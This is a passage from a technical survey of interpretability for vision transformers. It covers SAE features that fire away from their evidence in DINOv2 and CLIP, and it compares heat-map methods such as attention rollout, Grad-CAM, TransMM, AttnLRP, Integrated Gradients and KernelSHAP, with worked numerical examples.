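Han and colleagues attribute the rise with depth to the gradual mixing of information through self-attention, which fits the mechanism in the previous section. High-norm tokens may also contribute, since the floor behind a pile of pills is a likely place for them. Han and colleagues don't report the norms of the tokens where their features peak, so their results can't separate the two explanations. If high-norm tokens were the whole explanation, a model with registers should have hardly any features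 that fire away from their evidence.

### "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2

Fel and colleagues found such features in DINOv2 Base with four registers, using an SAE with 32,000 features, about eight of which are active per token. They looked for the features that matter most to a linear classifier that predicts ImageNet classes from the model's tokens. Many of these fired on the object or one of its parts, as expected, but the top few typically included one that fired almost everywhere except on the object.

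Fel and colleagues give the example of a feature that is important for the class "rabbit". Its activation map is bright on the patches around the rabbit and dark on the rabbit itself, so a researcher following the naming routine would call it "background". Fel and colleagues say this would be wrong, because the feature stops firing when the rabbit is absent, while a background feature would keep firing. They call such features "Elsewhere" concepts and describe their meaning as "not the object, but the object exists".

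The peak of "Despair" seems to have landed on the floor by accident. An "Elsewhere" feature is displaced in a regular way, since its activation map is nearly the negative of its evidence map. The bright patches form a coherent region with a clean outline, so a researcher could not tell from the activation map that the label "background" is wrong.

High-norm tokens probably don't explain the "Elsewhere" features, because registers largely suppress these tokens and Darcet and colleagues found them only in DINOv2 models larger than this one. The features must therefore fire mostly on ordinary patch tokens. Registers can make a model's attention maps cleaner without ensuring that its features fire on their evidence.

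The same dictionary contains hundreds of features that fire only on register tokens and one that fires only on the class token, so the naming routine can't handle any of them.

### How Fel and colleagues removed the object

The claim that the features vanish without the object rests on a method called RISE, which hides random parts of an image many times over. For each map, Fel and colleagues ran 8,000 masked copies of the image through the model and the SAE and recorded how strongly the feature fired. The score of a location i is the average activation over the copies in which it was visible:

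score(i) = average of f(x ⊙ m) over all masks m with m_i = 1

Here x is the image, m is a mask that is 0 where it hides the image and 1 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. f returns the feature's activation. The highest scores fell on the animal, even though the feature fired around it.

RISE, unlike the attribution maps for "Despair", changes the image and measures the result. It therefore supports the causal claim that hiding parts of the animal lowers the activation of a feature that fires somewhere else. This is the best evidence in either study that an individual feature can fire away from what activates it.

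The heat map is weaker evidence that the feature vanishes entirely when the rabbit is hidden. Suppose the masks hide the rabbit half the time and hide the background independently. If the activation falls from 1 to 0 whenever the rabbit is hidden, the rabbit gets a score of 1 and the background a score of 0.5. If the activation falls only to 0.5, the scores are 1 and 0.75. Heat maps usually stretch their colors from the lowest score to the highest, so the two cases look identical. Telling them apart would require removing the whole rabbit, filling the gap with plausible background and measuring how much activation is left. Fel and colleagues don't report this measurement. The masks also don't show whether the feature would stay active if a fox replaced the rabbit, which matters if the feature's label is to mention rabbits.

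Fel and colleagues believe the gap over the object appears because the model has learned a kind of spatial logic, in which background tokens record that the object is present somewhere else. They suggest this could help the model recognize partly hidden objects, though they don't test the idea.

The SAE itself might produce the same gap. Suppose every patch token carries some information that the image contains a rabbit. This is plausible, since Darcet and colleagues could often read the class of an image from a single random token. On the rabbit, more specific features for the animal and its parts might already account for this information. With only about eight active features per token, the SAE would then leave out the general feature. On the grass, no other feature would account for the information, so the general one would fire. The map would look like a negation even though the model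 had computed no negation. One could check this by measuring the tokens along the feature's direction before the SAE discards the weaker features. Under either explanation, the map highlights patches outside the rabbit even though the evidence is on the rabbit.

### How often "Elsewhere" features occur

Fel and colleagues do not count these features, and they describe their prevalence differently in different places. In a figure caption in the paper, they place the features among the three most important for "several" ImageNet classes and show rabbit, fox and cat. In the main text, they refer to a wide range of classes. In a November 2025 blog post, they go further and write that two features tend to dominate for each ImageNet class, one on the object and one elsewhere. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so these statements could describe very different numbers. All three published examples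 are animals, which photographers tend to show against a distinct background, so the results might differ for crowded scenes.

The way the paper measures importance also favors features that cover a large area. For each class, the score of a feature is

importance = (average activation over all tokens) × (alignment with the class)

where alignment is the product of the feature's direction with the classifier's weights for that class. Imagine an image of 256 patches in which an "Elsewhere" feature fires with strength 1 on 200 patches, and a rabbit feature fires with strength 2 on 40. If their alignments are 0.5 and 1, the "Elsewhere" feature scores 0.39 and the rabbit feature 0.31. The feature that fires on the background ranks higher, although it is half as strong and half as well aligned.

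The ranking is reasonable for this classifier because its input is the class token and the average of all patch tokens, so a weak signal on 200 patches adds up. A classifier that used only the class token might rank the features differently. The high ranks therefore show that "Elsewhere" features are useful to one common kind of classifier built on DINOv2, but they show much less about how DINOv2 itself uses those features.

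Many other features in the same dictionary fire where one would expect. When Fel and colleagues ranked features by their importance for segmentation instead of classification, all of the top 50 fired along the outlines of objects. How often researchers encounter misleading activation maps may therefore depend on the task they use to select features.

The dictionary also contains features whose evidence may not be in the picture. Three of them fire across the entire dataset and encode whether a token is at the left, right or bottom of the image. This information could come from the position vectors that the network adds to its tokens at the start. The lower part of a photograph usually shows ground, so the naming routine could easily label the bottom feature "grass" or "floor". Turning the photographs upside down would expose the mistake, because the feature would then fire on the sky.

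## How heat maps of a model's decision inherit the error

Researchers also use heat maps to explain a model's decisions, for example by showing which parts of a photograph led the model to classify it as "coffee". Many of these methods score the tokens of a late layer and then draw each score over the patch where the token started. Like the naming routine, this assumes that the token still represents that patch. A score that is correct for the token may therefore be wrong for the pixels it is drawn over.

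It helps to separate two quantities. Let c_i be the contribution of token i to the decision, and e_ij the share of token i's content that came from patch j. In a simplified network where such shares are well defined, the importance of patch j is

importance(j) = Σ_i c_i e_ij

Drawing c_i over patch i assumes that e_ii is 1 and every other share is 0. If the token on the tablecloth contributes most but got its content from the cup, the map highlights the tablecloth.

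Enlarging the heat map makes the error harder to notice. To compare attribution methods, *DAVE* (2026) stretches patch-level maps to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches, this turns 196 scores into 50,176 coloured pixels, and the smooth result looks as if each pixel had been scored separately.

### The class token's attention

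The simplest map shows the last layer's attention from the class token to each patch token, averaged over the H heads:

map(j) = (1/H) Σ_h a_h(CLS, j)

The method uses only these weights. But the class token receives from token j the weight multiplied by a value vector, and the map leaves out the value vector. In a hypothetical photograph of a coffee cup and a teapot in front of a blank wall, we can measure each value vector along the direction that raises the score for "coffee".

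| Patch | Attention weight | Value along "coffee" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Cup | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Teapot | 0.1 | −3 | −0.3 |

The wall is brightest on the map, although the cup contributed ten times as much. The teapot lowered the coffee score, but the map shows it as weak evidence for coffee. A value vector can have little effect because it is short, or because it points in a direction that does not affect the classifier's output, even if it is long. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) object to attention maps for the same reason in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, noting that a head's computation depends on its values as well as its queries and keys.

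In heat maps of real photographs, bright spots on an empty wall often come from high-norm tokens, which attract the class token's attention whichever patch they occupy. Such a spot correctly shows where the attention goes, but it is poor evidence that the wall affected the model's decision.

Features that receive little attention can also affect a model's decision. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) describes an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained models to give certain features minimal attention while still relying on them heavily. The resulting maps deceived human evaluators.

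### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to solve the location problem by following attention weights back to the input. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer, mixes the result equally with the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

Â_l = 0.5 A_l + 0.5 I

R = Â_L ⋯ Â_2 Â_1

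The map is the class token's row of R. Its input is the attention weights of all layers.

A hypothetical two-layer network processes an image with two patches, a cup and a cloth. In layer 1, the cup token gives 0.8 of its attention to itself and 0.2 to the cloth token. The cloth token gives 0.9 to the cup token and 0.1 to itself. The class token attends only to itself. In layer 2, the class token gives 0.2 to the cup token and 0.8 to the cloth token, so the last layer's attention map is four times as bright on the cloth as on the cup.

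After mixing with the identity, the cup token consists of 0.9 cup and 0.1 cloth, and the cloth token of 0.45 cup and 0.55 cloth. The class token's layer-2 weights become 0.1 for the cup token and 0.4 for the cloth token, with 0.5 left for itself. Rollout then gives

cup: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.27

cloth: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.23

The cup now scores higher, because rollout credits it with the content that reached the class token by way of the cloth.

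But the equal mixing is an assumption. If tokens kept 90 percent of their old content at each layer instead of half, the same calculation would give 0.027 for the cup and 0.073 for the cloth, reversing their order. Rollout also ignores value vectors. In the example, 0.18 of the cup's score comes through the cloth token. If the cup's value vector in layer 1 were zero, nothing would travel along that path, but the score would not change.

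Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer they trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and measured how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation between these changes and the scores was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention. For a sentiment classifier, they compared the scores with input gradients instead, and rollout's advantage was much smaller (0.13 against 0.09). They warn that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which uses rollout on models that predict a number, therefore treats rollout scores as describing the attention weights, not how the model's internal vectors change.

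Rollout can't explain a particular class either. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout estimates what reaches the class token regardless of which class scores highest. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, it therefore produces the same map for "dog" as for "cat".

### Grad-CAM on tokens

Grad-CAM does depend on the class. It uses the gradient of the class score y, which measures how y responds to small changes in the tokens. If A_ik is entry k of patch token i, the method computes

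α_k = average over all patch tokens i of ∂y/∂A_ik

map(i) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_ik)

The method uses the patch tokens of one late layer and their gradients. If the classifier reads only the class token, the patch tokens leaving the final layer can't affect the classifier's output and their gradients are zero, so the method has to use tokens from before the last self-attention step.

Grad-CAM was developed for convolutional networks, many of which average their final features over all locations before classifying the image. In those networks, the gradient for a given entry is the same at every location, so averaging it loses nothing. In a transformer, the gradient can differ from token to token. Suppose each token has only one entry, with value 1 and gradient 0.9 on the cup, and value 3 and gradient 0.1 on the cloth. Multiplying each value by its own gradient gives 0.9 for the cup and 0.3 for the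 cloth. Grad-CAM multiplies both values by the average gradient, 0.5, which gives 0.5 for the cup and 1.5 for the cloth, so the cloth appears brighter in the heat map.

HiResCAM, a variant described in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), would avoid this mistake because it multiplies each activation by its own gradient. However, it would still assign its score of 0.9 to the cup's token. Neither version estimates e_ij, so both draw a token's score over that token's patch even if the token's content came from elsewhere.

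### Attention weighted by gradients

The method of Chefer and colleagues, which later work calls TransMM, combines attention with gradients in every layer. It computes

Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

R ← R + Ā R

Here ∇A holds the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the plus sign means negative results become zero. R starts as the identity matrix, and the map is again the class token's row.

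The gradient brings the value vectors back into the calculation. Since token i receives a_ij v_j from token j, the gradient with respect to a_ij is g_i · v_j, where g_i is the gradient of the class score at the updated token. Each entry of ∇A ⊙ A is therefore a_ij (g_i · v_j), an estimate of how much this transfer raised the class score. For the cup, the wall and the teapot in the table above, the estimates would be 0.6, 0.06 and −0.3. TransMM then sets negative entries, such as the teapot's, to zero, so its map can't show evidence against a class.

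TransMM also appears to solve the location problem, because R tracks how tokens mix from the input upward. How well it does so depends on the size of the entries of Ā. In the two-layer example, with gradients of 1 throughout, the cup scores 1.08 and the cloth 0.92, the same ratio as in rollout. With gradients of 0.1, the cup scores 0.029 and the cloth 0.081. The direct transfer from the cloth token to the class token shrinks tenfold, but the indirect route from the cup through the cloth shrinks a hundredfold, because its score is a product of two entries.

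Chefer and colleagues note that gradients typically make these values small. They rescale the values in models that mix text and images through separate attention layers, but not in the plain rule for image classifiers. If the values are very small, a TransMM map is close to a sum of the class token's gradient-weighted attention over all layers, drawn at the tokens' own positions. The map would then have nearly the same location error as a single layer's attention map.

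### How the maps perform when patches are removed

Chefer and colleagues compared the methods on a Base vision transformer. They removed parts of ImageNet pictures in order of importance and recorded the model's accuracy. With a good map, accuracy falls quickly when the most important parts are removed first and slowly when they are removed last. The table shows the area under each accuracy curve.

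| Method | Most important removed first (lower is better) | Least important removed first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Class token's attention | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Grad-CAM on attention heads | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| TransMM | 17.32 | 54.61 |

The Grad-CAM version in this test worked on the last layer's attention maps instead of its tokens, so its poor result doesn't establish how well the token version would do. Rollout came fairly close to TransMM here, but a newer comparison is less favourable to it. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed all 196 patches one by one in both orders and took the difference between the two areas as its score. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27, against 0.34 to 0.38 for three other methods. On a two-class version of the VOC dataset, it scored 0.15, against 0.40 to 0.46. The paper's own method scored best both times, but rollout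 was also well behind the other two.

These methods are also hard to apply to many newer image models, which lack the parts the methods need. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 attribution methods on eight models. Rollout worked on only one of the seven transformer variants, because the others have no class token that attends to the whole image. Its maps there were stable but located objects poorly. Grad-CAM and its relatives run on more models, but they did badly on those with linear attention, a form of self-attention that needs less computation.

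### Maps that look right

Heat maps are often tested on whether they highlight the object. In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, Grad-CAM and related methods scored best on most transformers when the test was whether the map's peak fell inside a box around the object. Scoring the maps against the object's exact pixels showed that these methods led largely because the box test was too easy.

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) show in *HiLRP* that on datasets with large, centred objects, a fixed blob in the middle of the picture gets a near-perfect score on the peak test, even though it doesn't depend on the image. They also found that some methods that should divide the class score among the pixels instead produce maps that add up to zero. These maps still have a peak, which usually lies on the object.

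A heat map that highlights the object can also hide this misattribution. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, and the tokens on the boat have absorbed information about the water, a token map may highlight the boat. The map would look right and pass the test, even though the model relied on the water.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a different check, model randomization, which replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and computes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the model learned, however sensible it looks. The fixed blob would fail this check. The boat map could pass, because new weights would change the attention and the gradients, and therefore the map. Passing shows that a map depends on the model, but not that it puts the evidence in the right place.

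### Weighting maps by SAE features

Šula's thesis adds SAE features to TransMM, in a method called feature-gradient attribution. For each patch token t in a chosen layer, the method multiplies each feature's activation f_k by the effect that the feature's direction d_k has on the class score, and adds up the products:

s_t = Σ_k f_k (d_k · g_t)

Here g_t is the gradient of the class score at token t. The method converts the difference between s_t and the median over all patches into a factor called a gate. A gate above 1 strengthens what other tokens receive from t in the TransMM calculation, and a gate below 1 weakens it. The gates range from 1/50 to 50 for chest X-rays and from 1/10 to 10 for endoscopy images and ImageNet.

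Šula evaluated the maps with three metrics that replace image patches with an average value. Faithfulness Correlation replaces random groups of 20 patches and correlates the total score the map gives them with the change in the model's output. SaCo sorts the patches into groups by score, replaces each group separately and checks whether higher-scoring groups change the output more. The best possible SaCo result is 1. Pixel Flipping replaces patches one after another, starting with the highest-scoring.

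| Dataset and measure | TransMM | With SAE gates | With shuffled features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, SaCo | 0.459 | 0.507 | 0.434 |
| Chest X-rays, correlation | 0.309 | 0.442 | 0.319 |
| Endoscopy, SaCo | 0.504 | 0.656 | 0.567 |
| Endoscopy, correlation | 0.479 | 0.525 | 0.480 |
| ImageNet (CLIP), SaCo | 0.250 | 0.337 | 0.242 |
| ImageNet (CLIP), correlation | 0.314 | 0.358 | 0.250 |

The gates improved all six scores by statistically significant amounts. Pixel Flipping also improved, by 10.8 percent on X-rays, 3.5 percent on ImageNet and a non-significant 1.8 percent on endoscopy. One reason for caution is that Nishankar and colleagues, in the *HiLRP* paper, found Faithfulness Correlation indistinguishable from noise on every model they tested. Šula's correlations are well above zero, so the problem may depend on how one runs the test. The SaCo results also agree with the Faithfulness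 Correlation results.

It is less clear that the SAE features are responsible. In the last column of the table, Šula assigned the features' directions at random, so that each activation was multiplied by the wrong direction. Most of the improvement disappeared, which Šula takes as strong evidence that the meaning of the features matters. But the formula for s_t can be rearranged:

s_t = g_t · (Σ_k f_k d_k)

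The sum in brackets is the SAE's reconstruction of the token, apart from an offset. When the reconstruction is good, s_t is probably close to g_t · h_t, the gradient multiplied by the token, which doesn't require an SAE. Shuffling the directions destroys both their meaning and the reconstruction, so the control doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Computing the gates from g_t · h_t would distinguish between them, but Šula's comparisons don't include this.

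The method also partly assumes that a feature is active where the evidence for it lies in the image. Šula trained the X-ray and endoscopy SAEs only on patch tokens so that their features would reflect local image regions. He later acknowledges, citing Han and colleagues, that features in late layers may be less local, and suggests this as a reason gates there gave less consistent gains. The best combinations of gated layers were 2 to 4 for X-rays and 4, 6 and 7 for endoscopy, but the best combination for CLIP included layer 10 of 12.

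For example, if Fel and colleagues' "Elsewhere" feature for rabbits raises the score for "rabbit", the gates will strengthen the grass tokens on which it fires. Strengthening those tokens may be correct, but the map will credit the grass unless TransMM traces the tokens' content back to the animal.

Šula's tests would penalise this mistake because they alter the image, and covering the grass should change the output much less than covering the rabbit. The improved averages therefore suggest that such features don't dominate in the chosen layers. They don't rule out errors on individual images, and Šula found some cases where the gates made a map worse. In a picture of a giant panda, for example, a feature that responds to fur reduced the importance assigned to the panda's fur.

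### When a token map is correct

A token map can accurately show which tokens a model's decision depends on. An engineer who wants to speed up a model by dropping tokens before the last layer needs to know which ones the class token still depends on, regardless of where their content came from. If removing the cloth token at that point lowers the score for "coffee", the token mattered. But covering the cloth in the photograph may have little effect if the cup's content can still reach the same token.

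The distinction also matters less when tokens mostly describe their own patches. Going by Kravets and colleagues' results, drawing each token's score at that token's position is probably safer in DINOv2 than in CLIP.

For claims about pixels, a method can carry each token's score back to the image. Kim and colleagues start from a Grad-CAM-style score for each token, subtract its average over all classes and keep the positive part, μ_i. Instead of drawing μ_i at the token's position, they use it to weight the token's attribution map:

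map = Σ_i μ_i × (attribution map of token i)

In the two-layer example, if μ is 0.2 for the cup token and 0.8 for the cloth token, and rollout's layer-1 shares are correct, the combined map gives the cup 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.54 and the cloth 0.46. A token map would give them 0.2 and 0.8. For transformers, Kim and colleagues obtain the attribution maps with AttnLRP, which passes scores backward through the network. Integrated Gradients also avoids the location error, by using gradients with respect to the pixels. Both methods can still be wrong about how much a pixel contributed, but neither depends on a token's content having come from its own patch.

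## Tracing a feature's activation back to the image

Han and colleagues compute a feature's effective receptive field by applying an attribution method to the feature's activation instead of the model's output. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) had already done this in *AttnLRP* with a neuron in a language model. They collected the sentences that activated the neuron most and traced its activation back to individual words, mostly words about cold.

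### From a token to a map

Formally, the effective receptive field of feature k on image I is

ERF_k(I) = { (p, A(p | z_k, I)) : p ∈ I }

Here p is a patch, z_k is the feature's activation, and A is the patch's estimated contribution to that activation. The effective receptive field lists every patch with its value of A. Drawing these values over the image gives the attribution map.

The term "effective receptive field" comes from convolutional networks, where a unit's receptive field is the whole region that could influence it and its effective receptive field is the smaller area that has most of the influence in practice. In a vision transformer, the receptive field is the whole image after one self-attention layer, so only an estimate of actual influence is informative.

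With a method that works backward through the network, the steps are:

1. Choose an image and a feature, and find the token where the feature is most active. The activation there is the score to distribute.
2. Pass the score back through the SAE encoder. The encoder multiplies each entry of the token by a weight and adds up the products, so each entry receives the share that its product contributed.
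3. Pass these shares back through the transformer, layer by layer. Residual connections and MLPs keep the score at the same token, while self-attention moves part of it to the tokens that supplied information.
4. At the input, combine the scores for all entries of a patch into one number.

The last step can lose the sign of a patch's contribution. Kim and colleagues combine a patch's entries by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which is never negative. If two entries contribute 3 and −3, their net effect on the activation is zero, but the patch still scores about 4.2. A bright patch in such a map may therefore have raised the activation, lowered it or left it unchanged.

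A feature that fires at scattered tokens can have a different attribution map for each one, and the map for the most active token describes only that token.

### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP

Han and colleagues compare four ways to compute A: gradients, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and AttnLRP. The example with pills, a face and a floor shows how they differ. In that example, the feature's activation on the floor token was 2.2 after subtracting a threshold of 1.

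The simplest rule credits each patch with the amount it contributed to that token: 2.0 for the pills, 1.2 for the face and 0 for the floor itself.

If the attention weights are held fixed, the gradients of the activation with respect to the three values equal those weights (0.5, 0.4 and 0.1). The floor now gets a positive score even though it contributed nothing, because a gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution. Multiplying each gradient by its value recovers the contributions of 2.0, 1.2 and 0. But in deep networks, gradients are often so noisy that the resulting maps are hard to interpret.

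Integrated Gradients reduces this noise by averaging gradients along a path from a baseline image x′, for example a black one, to the real image x:

IG_p = (x_p − x′_p) × ∫₀¹ ∂z_k(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_p dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image fades in. The scores add up to the difference between the activation on the real image and the activation on the baseline. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, and Achtibat and colleagues used 20.

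In the example, we can fade in the three patch values instead of pixels. With a baseline of 0, the weighted sum passes the threshold when α reaches 0.3125. Before that point all gradients are zero, so each patch gets 68.75 percent of its contribution: 1.375 for the pills and 0.825 for the face. If the baseline gives every patch a value of 1 instead, the scores are 1.5, 0.8 and −0.1. Both sets add up to 2.2, but the floor's score is now negative because its value is below the baseline.

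KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players. A patch's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the activation, averaged over every order of revealing the patches. The pills add 1.0 if they are revealed before the face and 2.0 if they are revealed after it, so their Shapley value is 1.5. The face adds 0.2 if it comes before the pills and 1.2 if it comes after them, so its Shapley value is 0.7.

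An image with 196 patches has 2¹⁹⁶ possible combinations of visible patches. KernelSHAP therefore runs the model on a sample of them and fits a linear model to the results. Achtibat and colleagues divided each image into about 100 regions and used 2,000 samples. They set hidden regions to 0.5 because 0 gave less accurate maps.

KernelSHAP's runs show what happens when parts of the image are missing, but its scores average over those runs. At a threshold of 2.5, where the feature needs both the pills and the face, each would get a score of 0.35. Two patches that contribute equally and independently could get the same scores.

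### How AttnLRP handles attention

AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes a score backward through the network. At each layer, every input receives a share in proportion to its contribution. For a linear layer with weights w_ji and outputs y_j, the rule is

R_i = Σ_j (w_ji x_i / y_j) R_j

R is the score, usually called relevance. Software adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except that offsets such as the SAE's threshold absorb some of it.

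Self-attention doesn't fit this rule because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, the attention weights and the values. AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product equally between them. If o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j is the output of attention at token i, and n numbers its entries, the attention weight receives

R(a_ij) = Σ_n (a_ij v_jn / 2o_in) R(o_in)

The value vectors receive the other half. The weights' half then has to pass back through the softmax, the function that turns match scores s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d into attention weights:

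R(s_ij) = s_ij (R(a_ij) − a_ij Σ_m R(a_im))

This rule comes from approximating the softmax with a linear function, and it leaves some relevance unassigned. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this is appropriate because the softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't depend on them. Each match score's relevance is then split equally between the query and the key.

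In the example, 3.2 units of relevance reach the attention step, because the threshold accounts for −1. Half goes to the values, with 1.0 for the pills and 0.6 for the face. The other half goes to the attention weights. Match scores of 1.61, 1.39 and 0 would produce the example's weights. With those scores, the softmax rule gives 0.32 to the pills' match score and −0.06 to the face's. The face's match score gets a negative amount because the face's value of 3 is below the weighted average of 3.2, so more attention to the face would lower the sum. The softmax absorbs the remaining 1.33 of this half.

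After the credit is split between queries and keys, the pills have 1.16, the face 0.57 and the floor 0.13. The floor gets a small share because its query directed attention to the pills.

| Rule | Pills | Face | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount supplied | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 1.375 | 0.825 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
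| Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 1.16 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

All of the rules rank the pills first, but they disagree about the floor. (For simplicity, every row except the last holds the attention weights fixed. Real runs of the other methods let them change.)

Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods on class scores from a Base vision transformer. They removed image content once from most to least important and once in reverse, then measured the area between the two resulting curves. AttnLRP scored 6.19, KernelSHAP 4.71, Integrated Gradients 1.54, gradient times input 0.80, and random importance scores 0.01.

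Most of AttnLRP's lead over earlier versions of LRP seems to come from a change to the rule for linear layers rather than from its treatment of attention. For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues change this rule to give positive contributions more weight, which reduces noise. A simpler version of LRP that holds attention fixed scored 2.53 without this change and 6.06 with it, nearly as high as AttnLRP. They say that adjusting the rule's setting, γ, is crucial for accurate results in vision transformers.

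Han and colleagues also found that AttnLRP was the best of the four methods they compared for SAE features in CLIP, and Kim and colleagues found Integrated Gradients nearly as good. But when they measured how concepts in one layer of a convolutional network influence those in a later layer, Integrated Gradients did better than an older form of LRP. The best method may therefore depend on the network and on what is being explained.

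### Why a score is not an intervention

The main objection to these maps is that AttnLRP calculates its scores from one forward pass and doesn't test what the model does without the pills.

The difference can be large even in the simplified example. Suppose a covered patch receives no attention and the other weights grow in proportion. Covering the pills raises the floor token's weight on the face to 0.8, so the activation is 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4. This is only 0.8 below the original 2.2, although the pills supplied 2.0. Covering the face instead raises the weight on the pills to 0.83 and the activation to 2.33, even though the face has a positive score in every row of the table.

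The objection applies less strictly to Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, which run the model on altered images. Integrated Gradients, though, fades the whole image instead of removing patches one at a time. KernelSHAP does hide regions, but many of its test images have large parts missing and look unlike anything the model saw in training.

Both also depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, because x_p − x′_p is zero. The map for a feature that responds to black cats would then leave out most of the cat.

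AttnLRP needs no baseline image, but its scores can depend on how a programmer arranges a calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, splitting the relevance equally at each multiplication gives 2, 3 and 4 scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives each number a score of 8 in both cases.

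You et al. confirmed the problem in a small network with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and can therefore multiply its matrices in either order. They say only that standard attention may have the same problem.

They also used the language model BERT to compare AttnLRP with a version of LRP that holds attention fixed. Their reference was leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time and records how much the output changes. The simpler, fixed-attention version matched leave-one-out more closely, mainly because of the middle and late layers. This conflicts with Achtibat and colleagues' preference for AttnLRP, though the two groups used different tests. Leave-one-out is also an imperfect reference, since it may credit neither of two words when either alone is enough.

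Anyone who publishes an LRP map should therefore say which version produced it. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists DAVE among the methods that hold both attention and normalization fixed. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations for transformers didn't redistribute relevance through the MLPs.

### From "causal" to "concept-anchored"

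Han and colleagues (2025) call their method Causal Feature Explanation, or CaFE. In the 2026 follow-up, Kim and colleagues use essentially the same procedure but call it Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation, or CAFE. The new name fits their more cautious description of the maps as "attributional evidence".

Kim and colleagues list "interventional probes" as future work to strengthen their attributions. But they keep some older wording, writing that the maps help identify which pixels "actually" drive a feature's activation, which only an intervention could confirm.

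### When attribution methods agree

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about trusting a map more when several methods produce similar ones. The study covers one language model (GPT-2 Small), one SAE and one task, judging whether film reviews are positive or negative, and it includes no images.

They trained a small neural classifier to predict a review's sentiment from its SAE features. They scored how much each feature contributed to the prediction using three methods: a SHAP method designed for neural networks, Integrated Gradients, and a simpler gradient method. To measure the features' effects, they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

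| Comparison for 116 features | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Between attribution methods | 0.42 to 0.80 |
| Between attribution scores and the size of measured effects | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Between attribution scores and the direction of measured effects | −0.16 to −0.03 |

The methods agreed with one another much more than with the measured effects. Two of the three correlations with effect size were statistically significant, but none of the correlations with direction were.

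Part of the gap may arise because the attribution scores explain the classifier, while the interventions measure GPT-2's own output. If the two models use different features, a score could be accurate for the classifier and still fail to predict what GPT-2 does. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because they wanted to know which features matter to the language model.

They also edited 100 pairs of sentences for each of two tests, so that they knew what had changed. When they added a phrase such as "it was wonderful", the SHAP scores were fairly good at distinguishing features whose activation had changed from randomly chosen ones (0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they deleted the only emotional word in a sentence, the scores were close to chance (0.52).

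The study also uses SAE features to explain an output, whereas Han and colleagues use image patches to explain a feature when they compute its effective receptive field. It therefore doesn't show that their maps are wrong, but it does show that agreement between methods such as AttnLRP and Integrated Gradients would be weak evidence that a map is right, since methods that share assumptions can share errors.

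### Cost and naming

Activation maps take little compute because one forward pass through the model and the SAE produces maps for every feature in an image. An effective receptive field requires a separate calculation for each feature. With AttnLRP, each calculation takes about one backward pass, plus a forward pass that features from the same image can share.

Making AttnLRP maps of five images for each of PatchSAE's 49,152 features would take 245,760 backward passes. Integrated Gradients with 20 steps would take about 4.9 million, and KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples would take about 490 million forward passes. AttnLRP is therefore practical for large parts of a dictionary, while KernelSHAP is better suited to checking a few features.

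Someone still has to name what the map highlights. This is easier in a language model, where the name is often clear from the highlighted words. In an image, a highlighted region such as the spilled pills often fits several names, and using an automatic captioning model would not remove this ambiguity.

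## Testing a feature by changing the image

An attribution score is only a prediction. Checking it requires changing the image, running the model again and measuring the feature's new activation. Insertion and deletion tests do this patch by patch.

### Insertion and deletion tests

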